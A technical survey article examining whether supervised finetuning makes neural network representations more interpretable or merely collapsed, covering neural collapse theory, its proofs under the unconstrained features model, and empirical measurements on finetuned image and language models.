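# Does supervised finetuning make representations more interpretable or only more collapsed?

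## The question and the terms it needs

Supervised finetuning means training an already trained neural network further on labelled examples. For instance, a network that has learned general patterns from unlabelled photographs may then be trained on photographs labelled "goldfish" or "school bus". Finetuning usually makes the network more accurate at predicting the labels, and it also moves the network's internal representations of examples with the same label closer together. Interpretability researchers, who examine these representations to work out what a network has learned, can interpret this change in two ways. The network may now represent the labelled concepts more faithfully, or training may only have removed information that the labels don't cover.

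A network processes an input in stages called layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called activations, and this vector is the input's representation at that layer. In a mid-sized image model, the vector may have 768 entries, so each image becomes a point in a 768-dimensional space, and we can measure which images are close together.

### One plot, two readings

Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023), in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, drew a picture of this kind for data2vec-base, a twelve-layer image model. Its developers had pretrained it without labels to produce the same representation for an image and a partly masked copy, and had also released a version finetuned on ImageNet-1k, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Tětková and colleagues ran held-out images through both versions and reduced the representations to two dimensions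 with t-SNE, a method designed to keep near neighbours close together. In the last layer of the pretrained model, a handful of classes appear as blurred clouds of colour. After finetuning, the same classes form tight clusters with white space between them. Accuracy on validation images also rose, from 46.8% for a simple classifier on top of the frozen pretrained model to 83.6% for the finetuned model.

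On the faithful reading, finetuning has sharpened concepts that the pretrained model represented only vaguely. People often interpret such plots this way. *PolyT-GNN*, a 2026 study of shape-memory polymers, compares t-SNE plots from before and after finetuning and concludes that the finetuned network better captures chemically relevant similarities. Tětková and colleagues offer some indirect support. Classes that already formed well-connected regions before finetuning tended to be the ones the finetuned model recognised best, as one would expect if finetuning builds on existing structure. But the correlations were only 0.22 and 0.24, depending on the measure, which leaves most of the variation unexplained. Jensen (2025), in *Peeking inside AI brains*, a university news article about the later journal version, states the relation more firmly than those figures support.

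The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) presents the compression reading, in which training on class labels preserves the class and suppresses all other information about the example, including the information needed to outline objects in an image or fill in a missing part. The extreme case is neural collapse, a late-training state in which each example's representation equals the average for its class and the class averages are equally far apart.

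Both readings predict tight clusters, so we can't choose between them by looking at the plot. t-SNE also stretches dense regions and shrinks sparse ones, so a cluster's width on the page doesn't reliably show its width in the original space. The colours show the class each model predicted, so a misclassified image takes the colour of the wrong class and looks correctly classified. Tětková and colleagues prove that in the last layer, the region a linear classifier assigns to a class is always convex, meaning that a straight line between two of its points never leaves it. This is true of the pretrained model too, so its predicted classes were already cleanly divided in 768 dimensions, and some of the blur must come from the projection to two dimensions.

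A cluster can also look collapsed when it still has structure inside it. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, merged the ten classes of a small image dataset into five arbitrary pairs and trained a network on the merged labels. A plot of all the training images shows five compact clusters. A separate plot of the deer-and-truck cluster shows deer in one group and trucks in another, although the training labels did not distinguish them.

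### Measuring the spread of a class

Numbers do better than plots here, and the standard ones start from averages. Suppose there are $C$ classes, with $n_c$ examples in class $c$, and write $h_i^{(c)}$ for the representation of the $i$-th example of that class. The class mean $\mu_c$ is the average of these vectors, and the global mean $\mu_G$ is the average over all examples. Two matrices then describe the spread:

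$$\Sigma_W = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i=1}^{n_c}\left(h_i^{(c)}-\mu_c\right)\left(h_i^{(c)}-\mu_c\right)^\top$$

$$\Sigma_B = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\left(\mu_c-\mu_G\right)\left(\mu_c-\mu_G\right)^\top$$

The within-class covariance $\Sigma_W$ records how far examples scatter around their own class mean, direction by direction. The between-class covariance $\Sigma_B$ does the same for the class means around the global mean. The NC1 ratio compares them:

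$$\mathrm{NC1} = \frac{1}{C}\,\mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_W\,\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right)$$

Here Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and the dagger marks a pseudoinverse. The $C$ class means can differ from their global mean in at most $C-1$ independent directions, so $\Sigma_B$ has no ordinary inverse when the space has more than $C-1$ dimensions. The pseudoinverse inverts $\Sigma_B$ along the directions in which the class means differ and is zero along the rest. A lower NC1 ratio means more collapse, and zero means that no within-class scatter remains along the directions in which the class means differ.

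A small NC1 ratio in the trace form can coexist with considerable detail within each class, provided that the detail lies in directions the classifier does not need. Take two classes in a plane, with means at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and let the examples of each class have a variance of 0.02 horizontally and 0.5 vertically. The means differ only horizontally, so the NC1 ratio is half of 0.02, or 0.01. This looks like near-total collapse, even though the examples in each class still vary widely in the vertical direction. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) uses a simpler ratio, which divides the average squared distance of examples from their class mean by the average squared distance of the class means from the global mean. In this example, that ratio is 0.52. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer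 in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) builds on this distinction for models trained without labels, and examines collapse only along the directions relevant to a decision.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Knowing how far a class spreads does not tell a researcher what the representations contain. One common test is the linear probe. The researcher freezes the network, takes its representations of many examples and trains a linear classifier on them. For each class $k$ the classifier computes a weighted sum of the entries of the representation $z$,

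$$a_k(z) = \sum_j w_{k,j}\,z_j,$$

and it predicts the class with the largest sum. The 46.8% for the pretrained image model was a probe score. Probe scores and finetuned accuracy can differ a lot or a little. In the experiments of Tětková and colleagues the gap was 37 percentage points for photographs, about 9 for newsgroup posts and about 5 for readings from wrist-worn motion sensors. A high score shows that a very simple reader could extract the label. It is no proof that the network itself uses that information, and a low score may only mean that the information sits there in a form no linear classifier can pick up.

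Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder doesn't require anyone to decide in advance what to look for. It is a second network, trained to reconstruct an activation vector accurately as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry, together with its activation on an input, is a latent. Researchers collect the inputs on which a latent is most active and try to identify what they have in common, such as dog snouts or legal prose. Some latents may correspond to concepts nobody had thought to label.

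### Three meanings of "interpretable"

These tools go with different senses of "interpretable". In the weakest sense, the labels are readable, meaning that a linear probe can recover them from the representation. A more demanding sense requires nameable directions, which a person can give names that fit the inputs that activate them. The third sense, faithful concept structure, requires the geometry to match real distinctions and similarities among inputs, including ones the labels do not name. For example, huskies should lie nearer to wolves than to teapots, and huskies and poodles should still be distinguishable when both are labeled only "dog".

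Full neural collapse would make labels perfectly readable from the representations but leave very poor concept structure. Huskies and poodles, both labeled "dog", would all share one point. Similarities between classes would also be lost, because the class means would all be equally far apart, so a cat would be no closer to a dog than to a truck.

Real networks stop short of that, but they too can have readable labels without faithful structure. Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, tested six image models, including data2vec-base, before and after finetuning on ImageNet-1k. They first measured how well 27 broad categories of everyday objects held together in the last layer. The method links each image to its ten nearest neighbours, traces the shortest path between two images of the same category,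 and measures how much of the path stays inside that category. This score rose in all six models, by 9.6 to 51.5 percentage points. They then compared the models with people on an odd-one-out task, which involves picking the image least like the others from a set of three. Guessing gets a third of these right, and people agree with one another 67% of the time.

Finetuning had no consistent effect on that task. Agreement with people rose by 6.6 and 10.0 points in the two models whose pretraining had already used class labels, and hardly changed in two others. It fell in the two data2vec models, by 7.4 points for the base version, from 41.2% to 33.8%, which is about chance. So for the architecture in the plot, classification improved and the categories became more cohesive, while the similarities among objects became less like human ones. Human judgments are only one standard of faithfulness.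 The arrangement of data2vec's space matched them less well after finetuning, but the information was not necessarily lost. When Dorszewski and colleagues fitted a linear transformation of the space to the human answers, agreement in the finetuned models rose by 13 points on average. The effect of finetuning may also vary among concepts outside the label set. *On convex conceptual regions in deep network representations* (2023), the first version of the paper with the plot, reports that finetuning made label regions more convex, but that its effect on other concepts depended on how well they fitted the training objective.

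A representation can lack nameable directions even when its labels are readable. *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies prototype networks, image classifiers that explain a decision by matching patches of the image to stored examples. A bird classifier might match one patch to a typical beak and another to a typical wing. In practice, several prototypes of a class often settle on the same patch, so the explanation repeats itself. Jia and colleagues attribute this to neural collapse. If all the patches of a class converge on one mean vector, every prototype fitted to that class converges on it too, and there are no separate parts left to name. This argument goes beyond the original findings on neural collapse, which concern one last-layer vector per image, not the patches within an image. To prevent the repetition, Jia and colleagues force the prototypes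 of a class to be perpendicular to one another, and they report no loss of accuracy.

Even perpendicular directions may not match concepts that people can name. The classifier of Jia and colleagues scores an image chiefly by how much of it falls within the space that a class's prototypes span. Rotating the prototypes within that space does not change the space, and if the prototypes have equal weights, it does not change the score either. Training for accuracy therefore does little to favour a "beak" direction and a "wing" direction over two blends of both. Jia and colleagues had to add separate penalties that push each direction towards its own small part of the image.

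### Class labels and written responses

"Supervised finetuning" also has two meanings. In the experiments so far, the target is a class label from a fixed list, and training pushes all examples with the same label towards the same answer. Language model developers use the term for training on written responses, where the model learns to predict a good reply to a request, token by token. Such an example has no single class because the target changes at every position in the text, and two requests on the same subject may call for quite different replies.

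Class-label finetuning and finetuning on written replies differ in the training target, whatever the network. Tětková and colleagues finetuned RoBERTa, a language model, to sort newsgroup posts into 20 topics, which is class-label finetuning, as in the ImageNet case. The theory of neural collapse was developed around class labels. Whether it also applies to a model trained on written replies is a separate question, and a result about one kind of finetuning is not evidence about the other without further argument.

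### The claim that collapse helps

The idea that collapse is good for interpretability goes back to the paper that named neural collapse, *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained three kinds of image classifier on seven datasets and kept training after the networks had stopped making errors on the training examples. They observed four linked regularities, one of which was that each class shrank onto its mean, and wrote that the resulting symmetric geometry "confers important benefits, including better generalization performance, better robustness, and better interpretability." They reported measurements of generalization (accuracy on new examples) and robustness, but no experiment on interpretability, and they did not specify whether they meant readable labels, nameable directions or faithful concept structure.

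## How classification training pulls examples onto their class means

A network can classify every training image correctly and still have a positive training loss. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. A network that assigns the correct class a probability of 0.9 classifies the image correctly, but its loss on that image is still about 0.105, and the loss approaches zero only as the probability approaches 1. Training therefore keeps changing the weights after the network has stopped making errors on the training set. Papyan, Han and Donoho named this period the terminal phase of training and observed neural collapse during it.

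*Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* studied three standard convolutional architectures, VGG, ResNet and DenseNet, on seven image datasets ranging from MNIST, which has ten classes of handwritten digits, to ImageNet. Within each dataset, every class had the same number of training images. The paper repeatedly measured the last hidden layer's representations during training, which feed directly into the final linear classifier.

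### The four properties

Like a linear probe, the final classifier computes a score $w_c^\top h + b_c$ for each class $c$ from a representation $h$, and predicts the class with the highest score. Here $w_c$ is the class's weight vector and $b_c$ is its bias. As before, $\mu_c$ is the class mean and $\mu_G$ is the global mean. A fully collapsed network has four properties.

NC1, variability collapse: every training example sits on its class mean.

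$$h_i^{(c)} = \mu_c \quad\text{for every example } i \text{ of class } c$$

NC2, the simplex frame: measured from the global mean, the class means all have the same length, and every pair forms the same angle.

$$\|\mu_c-\mu_G\| = \|\mu_{c'}-\mu_G\|, \qquad \cos\left(\mu_c-\mu_G,\ \mu_{c'}-\mu_G\right) = -\frac{1}{C-1} \quad (c\neq c')$$

The full name of this arrangement is a simplex equiangular tight frame.

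NC3, self-duality: the classifier's weight vectors point in the same directions as the centred class means, with one scale factor $\alpha>0$ for all classes.

$$w_c = \alpha\,(\mu_c-\mu_G)$$

NC4, nearest class mean: the classifier picks the class whose mean lies closest.

$$\arg\max_c\left(w_c^\top h+b_c\right) = \arg\min_c \|h-\mu_c\|$$

NC4 follows from NC2 and NC3 when the global mean is at the origin and the biases are equal. The squared distance from $h$ to a class mean is $\|h\|^2 - 2\mu_c^\top h + \|\mu_c\|^2$. The first term doesn't depend on the class, and the last is the same for every class because the means have equal lengths, so the nearest mean is the one with the largest $\mu_c^\top h$. Since $w_c$ is a multiple of $\mu_c$, the class with the nearest mean also has the highest score.

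Papyan and colleagues measured NC1 with the trace form of the NC1 ratio. For NC2, they measured how much the lengths of the centred means varied, how much the cosines between them varied from pair to pair, and how far those cosines were from $-1/(C-1)$. For NC3, they rescaled the classifier's weights and the centred means to the same size and measured the difference between them. For NC4, they measured the share of images on which the network and the nearest-mean rule disagreed. All of these measures fell during the terminal phase.

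### Representations as free variables

The training procedure doesn't specify such a symmetric arrangement, so the result needed an explanation. A full mathematical treatment of a deep network is very hard because every weight in every layer affects an image's final representation. Mixon, Parshall and Pi (2020), in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features*, simplified the problem by leaving out the earlier layers. Their unconstrained features model keeps only the final classifier and a vector representing each training example. It treats these vectors as free variables that training can move anywhere, because large networks can fit almost any assignment of outputs to their training examples.

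Mixon and colleagues used a squared-error loss. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, analysed a version closer to common practice, with cross-entropy and weight decay, which is a penalty on the squared size of the parameters. With $C$ classes of $n$ examples each, their training objective is

$$f(W,H,b)=\frac{1}{Cn}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_c\left(h_i^{(c)}\right)+\frac{\lambda_W}{2}\sum_{c}\|w_c\|^2+\frac{\lambda_H}{2}\sum_{c,i}\left\|h_i^{(c)}\right\|^2+\frac{\lambda_b}{2}\|b\|^2 ,$$

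where $\ell_c$ is the cross-entropy loss of a representation whose correct class is $c$:

$$\ell_c(h)=\log\left(1+\sum_{j\neq c}\exp\left[(w_j^\top h+b_j)-(w_c^\top h+b_c)\right]\right).$$

The penalty term $\lambda_H$ on the representations is unusual, because developers normally apply weight decay to all of a network's weights and not to its activations. But small weights in the earlier layers keep an image's representation short, so penalising those weights indirectly penalises the representation too. Zhu and colleagues compared the two penalties by training a small ResNet with each on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. Collapse proceeded comparably, and test accuracy was 77.92% with the penalty on the representations and 78.42% with ordinary weight decay.

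### Why a class shrinks to one point

NC1 has a short proof in this model. Suppose that training has found values of $W$, $H$ and $b$ that make $f$ as small as possible. Hold the classifier fixed at those values and look only at the representations. The objective now splits into separate pieces, one per example, since no term contains two representations at once. The piece for an example of class $c$ is

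$$\varphi_c(h)=\frac{1}{Cn}\,\ell_c(h)+\frac{\lambda_H}{2}\|h\|^2 .$$

The loss $\ell_c$ is convex in $h$, meaning that its graph between any two points never rises above the chord joining them. This is a standard property of the logarithm of a sum of exponentials of linear functions. The squared length is strictly convex, meaning that its graph between the two points lies strictly below the chord. The sum of a convex function and a strictly convex one is strictly convex, so $\varphi_c$ is strictly convex. It also grows without bound as $h$ gets longer, so it has a minimum.

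That minimum is unique, because if two different points both attained it, the point halfway between them would have a lower value. Every example of class $c$ must sit at this point, since moving an example there from anywhere else would lower $f$. The function $\varphi_c$ depends on the class $c$ but not on the example $i$, so the point is the same for the whole class. NC1 therefore holds, and two goldfish photographs have the same representation however different they look.

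Setting the gradient of $\varphi_c$ to zero gives the location of the point:

$$h=\frac{1}{\lambda_H C n}\sum_{j\neq c}p_j\,(w_c-w_j),$$

where $p_j$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to the wrong class $j$. The representation is a weighted sum of the differences between the correct class's weight vector and the others. It has no component in any other direction.

The gradient of the loss moves $h$ only along the differences between weight vectors, because moving $h$ in a direction that changes no difference between scores leaves the loss unchanged. With ten classes, at most nine of these differences are independent. The ResNet that Zhu and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 has 512-dimensional representations, so for a given classifier the loss has zero gradient in at least 503 directions. In those directions, only weight decay shrinks the variation within a class, at a rate set by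 $\lambda_H$.

Mixon and colleagues study a version without penalties, in which collapsed arrangements are only some of the many that fit the labels perfectly. An example's representation can vary by any amount in directions the classifier ignores without affecting the fit. Starting values close to zero favour collapse in their model. They show that early in training, the part of the representations that all examples of a class share grows exponentially, while the remainder stays bounded. The spread within a class becomes small relative to the distance between classes because that distance grows. In their simulation, with three classes of three examples each in 15 dimensions, smaller starting values brought the final state closer to full collapse.

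Finetuning starts from a pretrained network, whose representations are far from zero and already differ in many ways within each class. Without weight decay, nothing in the model would remove the differences in directions the classifier ignores. Weight decay shrinks them, but perhaps slowly, and finetuning may end long before they disappear.

### Why the class means spread out evenly

Once each class sits on one point, we still need to find where the points lie. The argument assumes classes of equal size and starts from the scores of the wrong classes. Suppose a classifier with the classes cat, tiger and truck sees an image of a cat and gives scores of 5 for cat, 2 for tiger and 0 for truck. Tiger might score higher than truck because tigers look more like cats. The loss is $\log(1+e^{-3}+e^{-5})$, or about 0.055. If tiger and truck both scored 1, which keeps their average the same, the loss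 would be $\log(1+2e^{-4})$, or about 0.036. For a given average gap between the right score and the wrong ones, cross-entropy is always lowest when all the wrong scores are equal. Zhu and colleagues derive this from Jensen's inequality, by which the average of several numbers' exponentials is at least the exponential of their average.

The next step concerns the size of the gap. A larger gap lowers the loss, but it requires longer vectors, which the penalties make expensive. Writing $\bar w$ for the average of the weight vectors, and leaving the biases aside, the average gap for class $c$ is

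$$\frac{C}{C-1}\,(w_c-\bar w)^\top\mu_c .$$

For a given total squared length, the sum of these products is largest when $\bar w$ is zero, since a shared component adds length without widening the gap, and when each $\mu_c$ points in the same direction as its own $w_c$, which is NC3. Because the loss falls more and more slowly as the gap widens, it is also best to give every class the same gap, which makes the lengths equal too.

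The angle then follows from simple algebra. The weight vectors add up to zero, they have a common length $r$, and the wrong scores are all equal, so $w_c^\top w_j$ has the same value for every $j\neq c$. Multiplying the sum of the weight vectors by $w_c$ gives

$$0=w_c^\top\sum_{j}w_j=r^2+(C-1)\,w_c^\top w_j, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \cos(w_c,w_j)=-\frac{1}{C-1}.$$

The class means are multiples of the weight vectors, so both sets have the same pairwise angles. No larger common angle is possible. The squared length of a sum of $C$ unit vectors with common cosine $t$ is $C+C(C-1)t$, and since this can't be negative, $t$ can't be below $-1/(C-1)$.

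With three classes, the means could lie at $(1,0)$, $(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ and $(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$, the corners of an equilateral triangle. With four they form a regular tetrahedron. The angles approach a right angle as the number of classes grows:

| Classes | Cosine between two class means | Angle | Distance between two means of length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1/2 | 120° | 1.73 |
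| 10 | −1/9 | 96.4° | 1.49 |
| 1,000 | −1/999 | 90.06° | 1.41 |

In each row, every pair of classes is the same distance apart. A ten-class network that reached this state would place "cat" 1.49 units from both "tiger" and "truck". Given a cat image, it would also assign tiger and truck exactly the same small probability. Papyan and colleagues remark that in the collapsed state no two classes are easier to confuse than any others. The similarity between cat and tiger disappears because, as the score calculation shows, any extra score for "tiger" on a cat image raises the training loss.

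The assignment of classes to corners is also arbitrary, since rotating or relabelling the frame leaves the minimum of $f$ unchanged. Zhu and colleagues therefore fixed the final classifier as a simplex frame before training and trained only the other layers. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, these networks were as accurate as networks with a trained classifier. So a network can learn these classes just as well when its designers place them at equal distances without considering what they contain.

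A simplex frame of $C$ classes spans $C-1$ dimensions, so 1,000 classes need 999. The data2vec-base model, whose clusters visibly tightened after finetuning on ImageNet-1k, has 768-dimensional representations. An exact simplex frame can't fit in that space, though each class can still shrink to a point.

### Whether training finds the collapsed state

Gradient descent isn't guaranteed to reach the best possible solution, but this is less of a problem for NC1 than for the other neural collapse properties. With a fixed classifier, $\varphi_c$ has only one point where its gradient is zero, so examples of a class coincide at every stationary point of the penalised model. Some of these points are useless. If all weights and representations are zero, the examples within each class coincide, but the classes are also indistinguishable. Strong enough penalties can even make this the best solution.

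Zhu and colleagues prove that the objective's only local minima are its best solutions, which form a simplex frame, provided that the representations have more dimensions than there are classes. Every other point where the gradient is zero is a saddle point, from which some direction leads downhill, and gradient descent from a random start almost surely escapes it. They also trained ResNets on MNIST and CIFAR-10 for 200 passes through the data with three different optimisation algorithms, and all four measures of collapse fell towards zero with each.

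Training can take a long time to escape a saddle point, however. In *Diagonalizing the Softmax*, Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2025) analyzed the full training path of the unconstrained model with cross-entropy and no weight decay. They proved that the class means converge to the simplex frame, but that from some starting points training stays near an uncollapsed saddle point for an arbitrarily long time. With eight or more classes, the means can even move away from the frame before approaching it. The proof covers balanced classes and a special family of starting values in which all examples of a class already coincide, so it describes how the means come to be arranged, not how a class contracts. They also show that the usual random starting values near zero steer training away from the slow regions, but finetuning doesn't start from such values.

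### What the model leaves out

The model's largest omission is the input. *Neural Collapse*, a review by Kothapalli (2022), says the model treats the representations as "disconnected from the previous layers, including input". A photograph enters only through its label, so replacing all the goldfish photographs with pictures of teapots and keeping the labels would leave the mathematics the same. This fits an experiment in which Zhu and colleagues obtained collapse even with randomly assigned labels.

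Mixon and colleagues point out that the model's representations exist only for the training set, so it can't generalise to a test set. Many different networks can place the training images at the same collapsed points but give different outputs for other images. The three optimisation algorithms, for example, all produced networks that collapsed on the training images, but their test accuracies differed notably. Researchers interviewed about later work on the subject in AIhub's *Investigating neural collapse in deep classification networks* (2022) report seeing collapse on test data too, "but at a much slower rate".

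Leaving out the earlier layers also ignores the penalty that weight decay puts on their weights. In a real network, those weights have to pull two very different photographs onto one point, and if the penalty for doing so is large enough, the best solution might keep the photographs apart. *Neural Collapse Is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025) examines this problem for two widely used kinds of network. ResNets and transformers both consist of many blocks, each of which adds a correction to its input and passes the sum on. The paper proves that as the number of blocks grows, the penalty for moving the examples can shrink to zero.

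For example, suppose a network represents its input as a single number and must multiply it by $e^2$, about 7.39. Each of its $L$ blocks multiplies by $1+x$, where $x$ is the block's weight. Setting $x=2/L$ gives roughly the right answer when $L$ is large. With 10 blocks, the product is 6.19 and the sum of the squared weights is 0.4. With 100 blocks, the product is 7.24 and the sum is 0.04, so the deeper network gets closer to the target with a smaller penalty. In the full proof, separate groups of blocks move the training examples one at a time along smooth paths to their places in the frame, and the total penalty falls in proportion to $1/L$. The last layer is then nearly as free as in the unconstrained model.

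With balanced classes, every optimal solution of a deep enough network is therefore approximately collapsed. The upper bound on its distance from exact collapse shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt L$, where $L$ is the number of blocks, so quadrupling the number of blocks would halve the bound. Súkeník and colleagues measure within-class collapse with the simpler ratio that Hui and colleagues use. This ratio counts the spread in every direction, so the result also covers the directions that the trace form ignores. It also requires identical inputs to have identical labels, which is not true of ordinary text prediction.

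The theorem holds for ordinary weight decay when each block has one linear layer, but many real networks have two per block. With two, the effect of a block in the example becomes $1+x^2$, each weight must be about $\sqrt{2/L}$, and the sum of the squares no longer falls with depth. For these networks, Súkeník and colleagues prove collapse only for the case where weight decay in all but the last layer becomes weaker as depth increases. With constant weight decay, they give a dataset for which the best solution doesn't collapse. It is still an open problem what the best solutions look like in general.

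In their experiments, deeper networks collapsed further, as predicted. They trained networks of 2 to 34 blocks on two image collections and a set of film reviews for 5,000 passes through the data, much longer than a typical finetuning run. The theorem concerns the best solutions and does not guarantee that training finds one.

### Label codes and unequal classes

The equal spacing of classes and the shrinking of each class have different causes, as changing the labels shows. Classifiers normally use one-hot labels. With three classes, the targets are $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, which are equally far apart. In *The role of class encoding in neural collapse*, Massion, Makhlouf and Massart (2026) studied other target vectors, using the unconstrained model with squared error.

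Massion and colleagues prove that NC1 holds for every choice of targets. Their proof replaces the representations of a class by their average. By Jensen's inequality, this lowers the penalty on the representations unless they were already identical, and it doesn't raise the squared error, so they must be identical in the best solution. NC3 can fail, because rotating all the target vectors rotates the classifier's weights but not the representations, so the two no longer line up. Whether NC2 holds depends on the targets, and the paper leaves open exactly which ones produce a simplex frame. One-hot targets produce one if the classifier has a bias. Without a bias, the class means end up at right angles to one another, but subtracting the global mean turns these into a simplex frame, and in both arrangements every pair of class means is the same distance apart.

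Overlapping targets can restore some similarity between classes. In the squared-error model with no bias and very weak penalties, the table of inner products between class means is proportional to the matrix square root of the corresponding table for the target vectors. Suppose "cat" and "tiger" have unit-length targets with an inner product of one half, and "truck" has a target at right angles to both. The cosine between the class means is then about 0.27 for cat and tiger and zero for cat and truck. The network would place cats nearer to tigers than to trucks only because whoever wrote the labels built in that similarity, and it would still map all cats to one point.

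Unequal class sizes have a similar effect. A class with more examples contributes more to the total loss, so giving every class the same gap is no longer best, and the frame loses its symmetry. Earlier work that Garrod and colleagues summarise shows how the best arrangement departs from the simplex frame, depending on the degree of imbalance and the number of classes. The proof of NC1, however, does not require equal class sizes, because training still minimises the same function for any two examples of a rare class. Massion and colleagues state their version of NC1 for balanced classes, but their proof also works without that condition.

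### Collapse as compression

In a fully collapsed last layer, the representation of a training image depends only on its label. A vector that can take only $C$ values carries at most $\log_2 C$ bits of information about the input, which is about 3.3 bits for ten classes and just under 10 for 1,000, even when the vector has hundreds of entries. A linear probe could still guess that a photograph labeled "school bus" shows an outdoor scene, because most school buses are outdoors, but it could not tell whether the bus was in snow or sunshine.

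Tight clusters can be read as compression. Zhu and colleagues connect collapse to the information bottleneck, a hypothesis that networks keep only the information they need to predict the label. Deep networks are trainable because each layer is designed to roughly preserve the distances among its inputs, and they see collapse as conflicting with this principle. They write that collapse "neglects intrinsic data structures" and suggest that avoiding it may require a different loss function.

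The proof of NC1 supports the compression reading more directly than the faithful one. A class shrinks to a point whether or not its members have anything in common, so a tight cluster of training examples is not evidence that the network has found a real concept. But within-class variation disappears completely only in the limit, and the result applies only to the last layer and the training examples. Researchers disagree about whether trained networks come near that limit. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* (2024), for example, rejects neural collapse as a description of observed representations.

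## How much collapse ordinary finetuning produces

Most evidence for neural collapse comes from networks trained from scratch, often for many epochs after training error reached zero. Finetuning changes the weights in small steps and usually stops much sooner, so it might draw the representations within each class closer together without reaching anything near full collapse. Only measurements on finetuned models can settle this, and few such measurements exist.

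### Measurements on finetuned image and text models

The most direct measurements of collapse come from *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025), a study of why retraining only the final classifier, on data held out from finetuning, can reduce errors in networks that rely on misleading cues. For example, in Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs, about 95% of the training images of waterbirds have water in the background, and about 95% of those of landbirds have land. A network finetuned on these images tends to misclassify a waterbird standing on land.

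Hill and colleagues suspected that neural collapse was the reason. If finetuning had pulled the training images onto class means dominated by the usual backgrounds, the original classifier would be biased. The held-out images would still be spread out, so a classifier trained on them might do better.

To test this, they finetuned ResNet-50, an image model pretrained on ImageNet, on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces labelled by hair colour. They also finetuned BERT-Base, a pretrained language model, on CivilComments and MultiNLI. CivilComments contains online comments labelled as toxic or not, and MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences labelled by whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. All four tasks use class labels, so the theory of neural collapse should apply.

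In each case the NC1 ratio fell during the first few passes through the data and then stayed roughly level. Hill and colleagues saw no strong evidence of collapse within the usual number of training steps. After more than three times as many steps, the ratio was still not approaching zero. The ratio on the training examples stayed within a factor of ten of the ratio on held-out examples. Swin-Tiny, an image transformer, gave the same result on the two image datasets.

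They therefore gave up the hypothesis. Retraining the classifier helped mainly when the held-out set contained a better balance of common and rare combinations, such as waterbirds on land. This improvement is evidence that some variation survived. If the representations of all held-out bird photographs had collapsed to two points, any new linear classifier would have given the same answer for every photograph at a point, so it could not have corrected only some of the waterbirds there.

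Three of the four datasets have only two classes, so for them the trace form of the NC1 ratio measures spread only along the line through the two class means. Examples of the same class remained spread out even along this line, the direction that matters most for the label.

The ResNet-50 vectors in the study have 100,352 entries, which is 2,048 channels at each of 49 image positions. This suggests that the study measured activations from before the network averages over positions. The network's final classifier normally reads only the 2,048 averages. Two photographs can have the same averages even if the bird is on the left in one and on the right in the other, so the averaged vectors may have collapsed further than the reported ratios indicate.

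The estimates are also noisy. Storing the full matrices would have taken up to 425 gigabytes, so Hill and colleagues estimated the trace by multiplying with random vectors, ten for the image datasets and three for the text datasets. Their argument that the error shrinks as representations get longer assumes that the matrix has many eigenvalues of similar size, but with two classes it has only one nonzero eigenvalue. By their variance formula, the standard deviation of an estimate from $m$ random vectors is then at least $\sqrt{2/m}$ times the true value, or about 45% for ten vectors and 82% for three. Estimates this noisy can't show whether the ratio fell by a third, though they would very likely reveal a hundredfold fall.

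### Cross-entropy without pretraining

Collapse can also be incomplete without finetuning. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) notes that results varied widely in the original experiments of Papyan and colleagues. The ratio of within-class to between-class variance was about 0.0001 on MNIST, the easiest task, but exceeded 1 on a subset of ImageNet with 600 images per class.

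Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Collapse by Design*, report that plain cross-entropy also falls short on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Their main measure is the effective rank, which estimates how many directions a set of vectors really uses. For a matrix with singular values $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$, it is

$$\mathrm{erank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big),\qquad p_i=\frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j\sigma_j}.$$

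The effective rank of a class's covariance matrix is 10 if its representations vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, and close to 1 if one direction accounts for nearly all the variation.

| Training images, plain cross-entropy | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank within a class | 22.5 | 96.4 |
| Effective rank of the class means | 8.6 | 57.1 |
| Value for a simplex frame of class means | 9 | 99 |

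The figures for the class means are more informative. On CIFAR-10, the means have an effective rank close to 9, the number of directions a simplex frame needs. On CIFAR-100, their effective rank is far below the corresponding 99, so some directions carry much more of the difference between classes than others. That would happen if, for example, one direction separated all the animals from all the vehicles. The means may therefore preserve some similarity between classes, although effective rank alone can't show that it matches real similarities.

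The effective rank within a class also doesn't measure the class's variance, although Koromilas and colleagues interpret it that way, with zero as the ideal. The formula divides by the sum of the singular values, which removes all information about size, so a class that shrinks a thousandfold in every direction keeps the same effective rank. The value also can't drop below 1 while any variation remains. An effective rank of 96.4 shows that the leftover variation points in many directions, but that variation could still be tiny.

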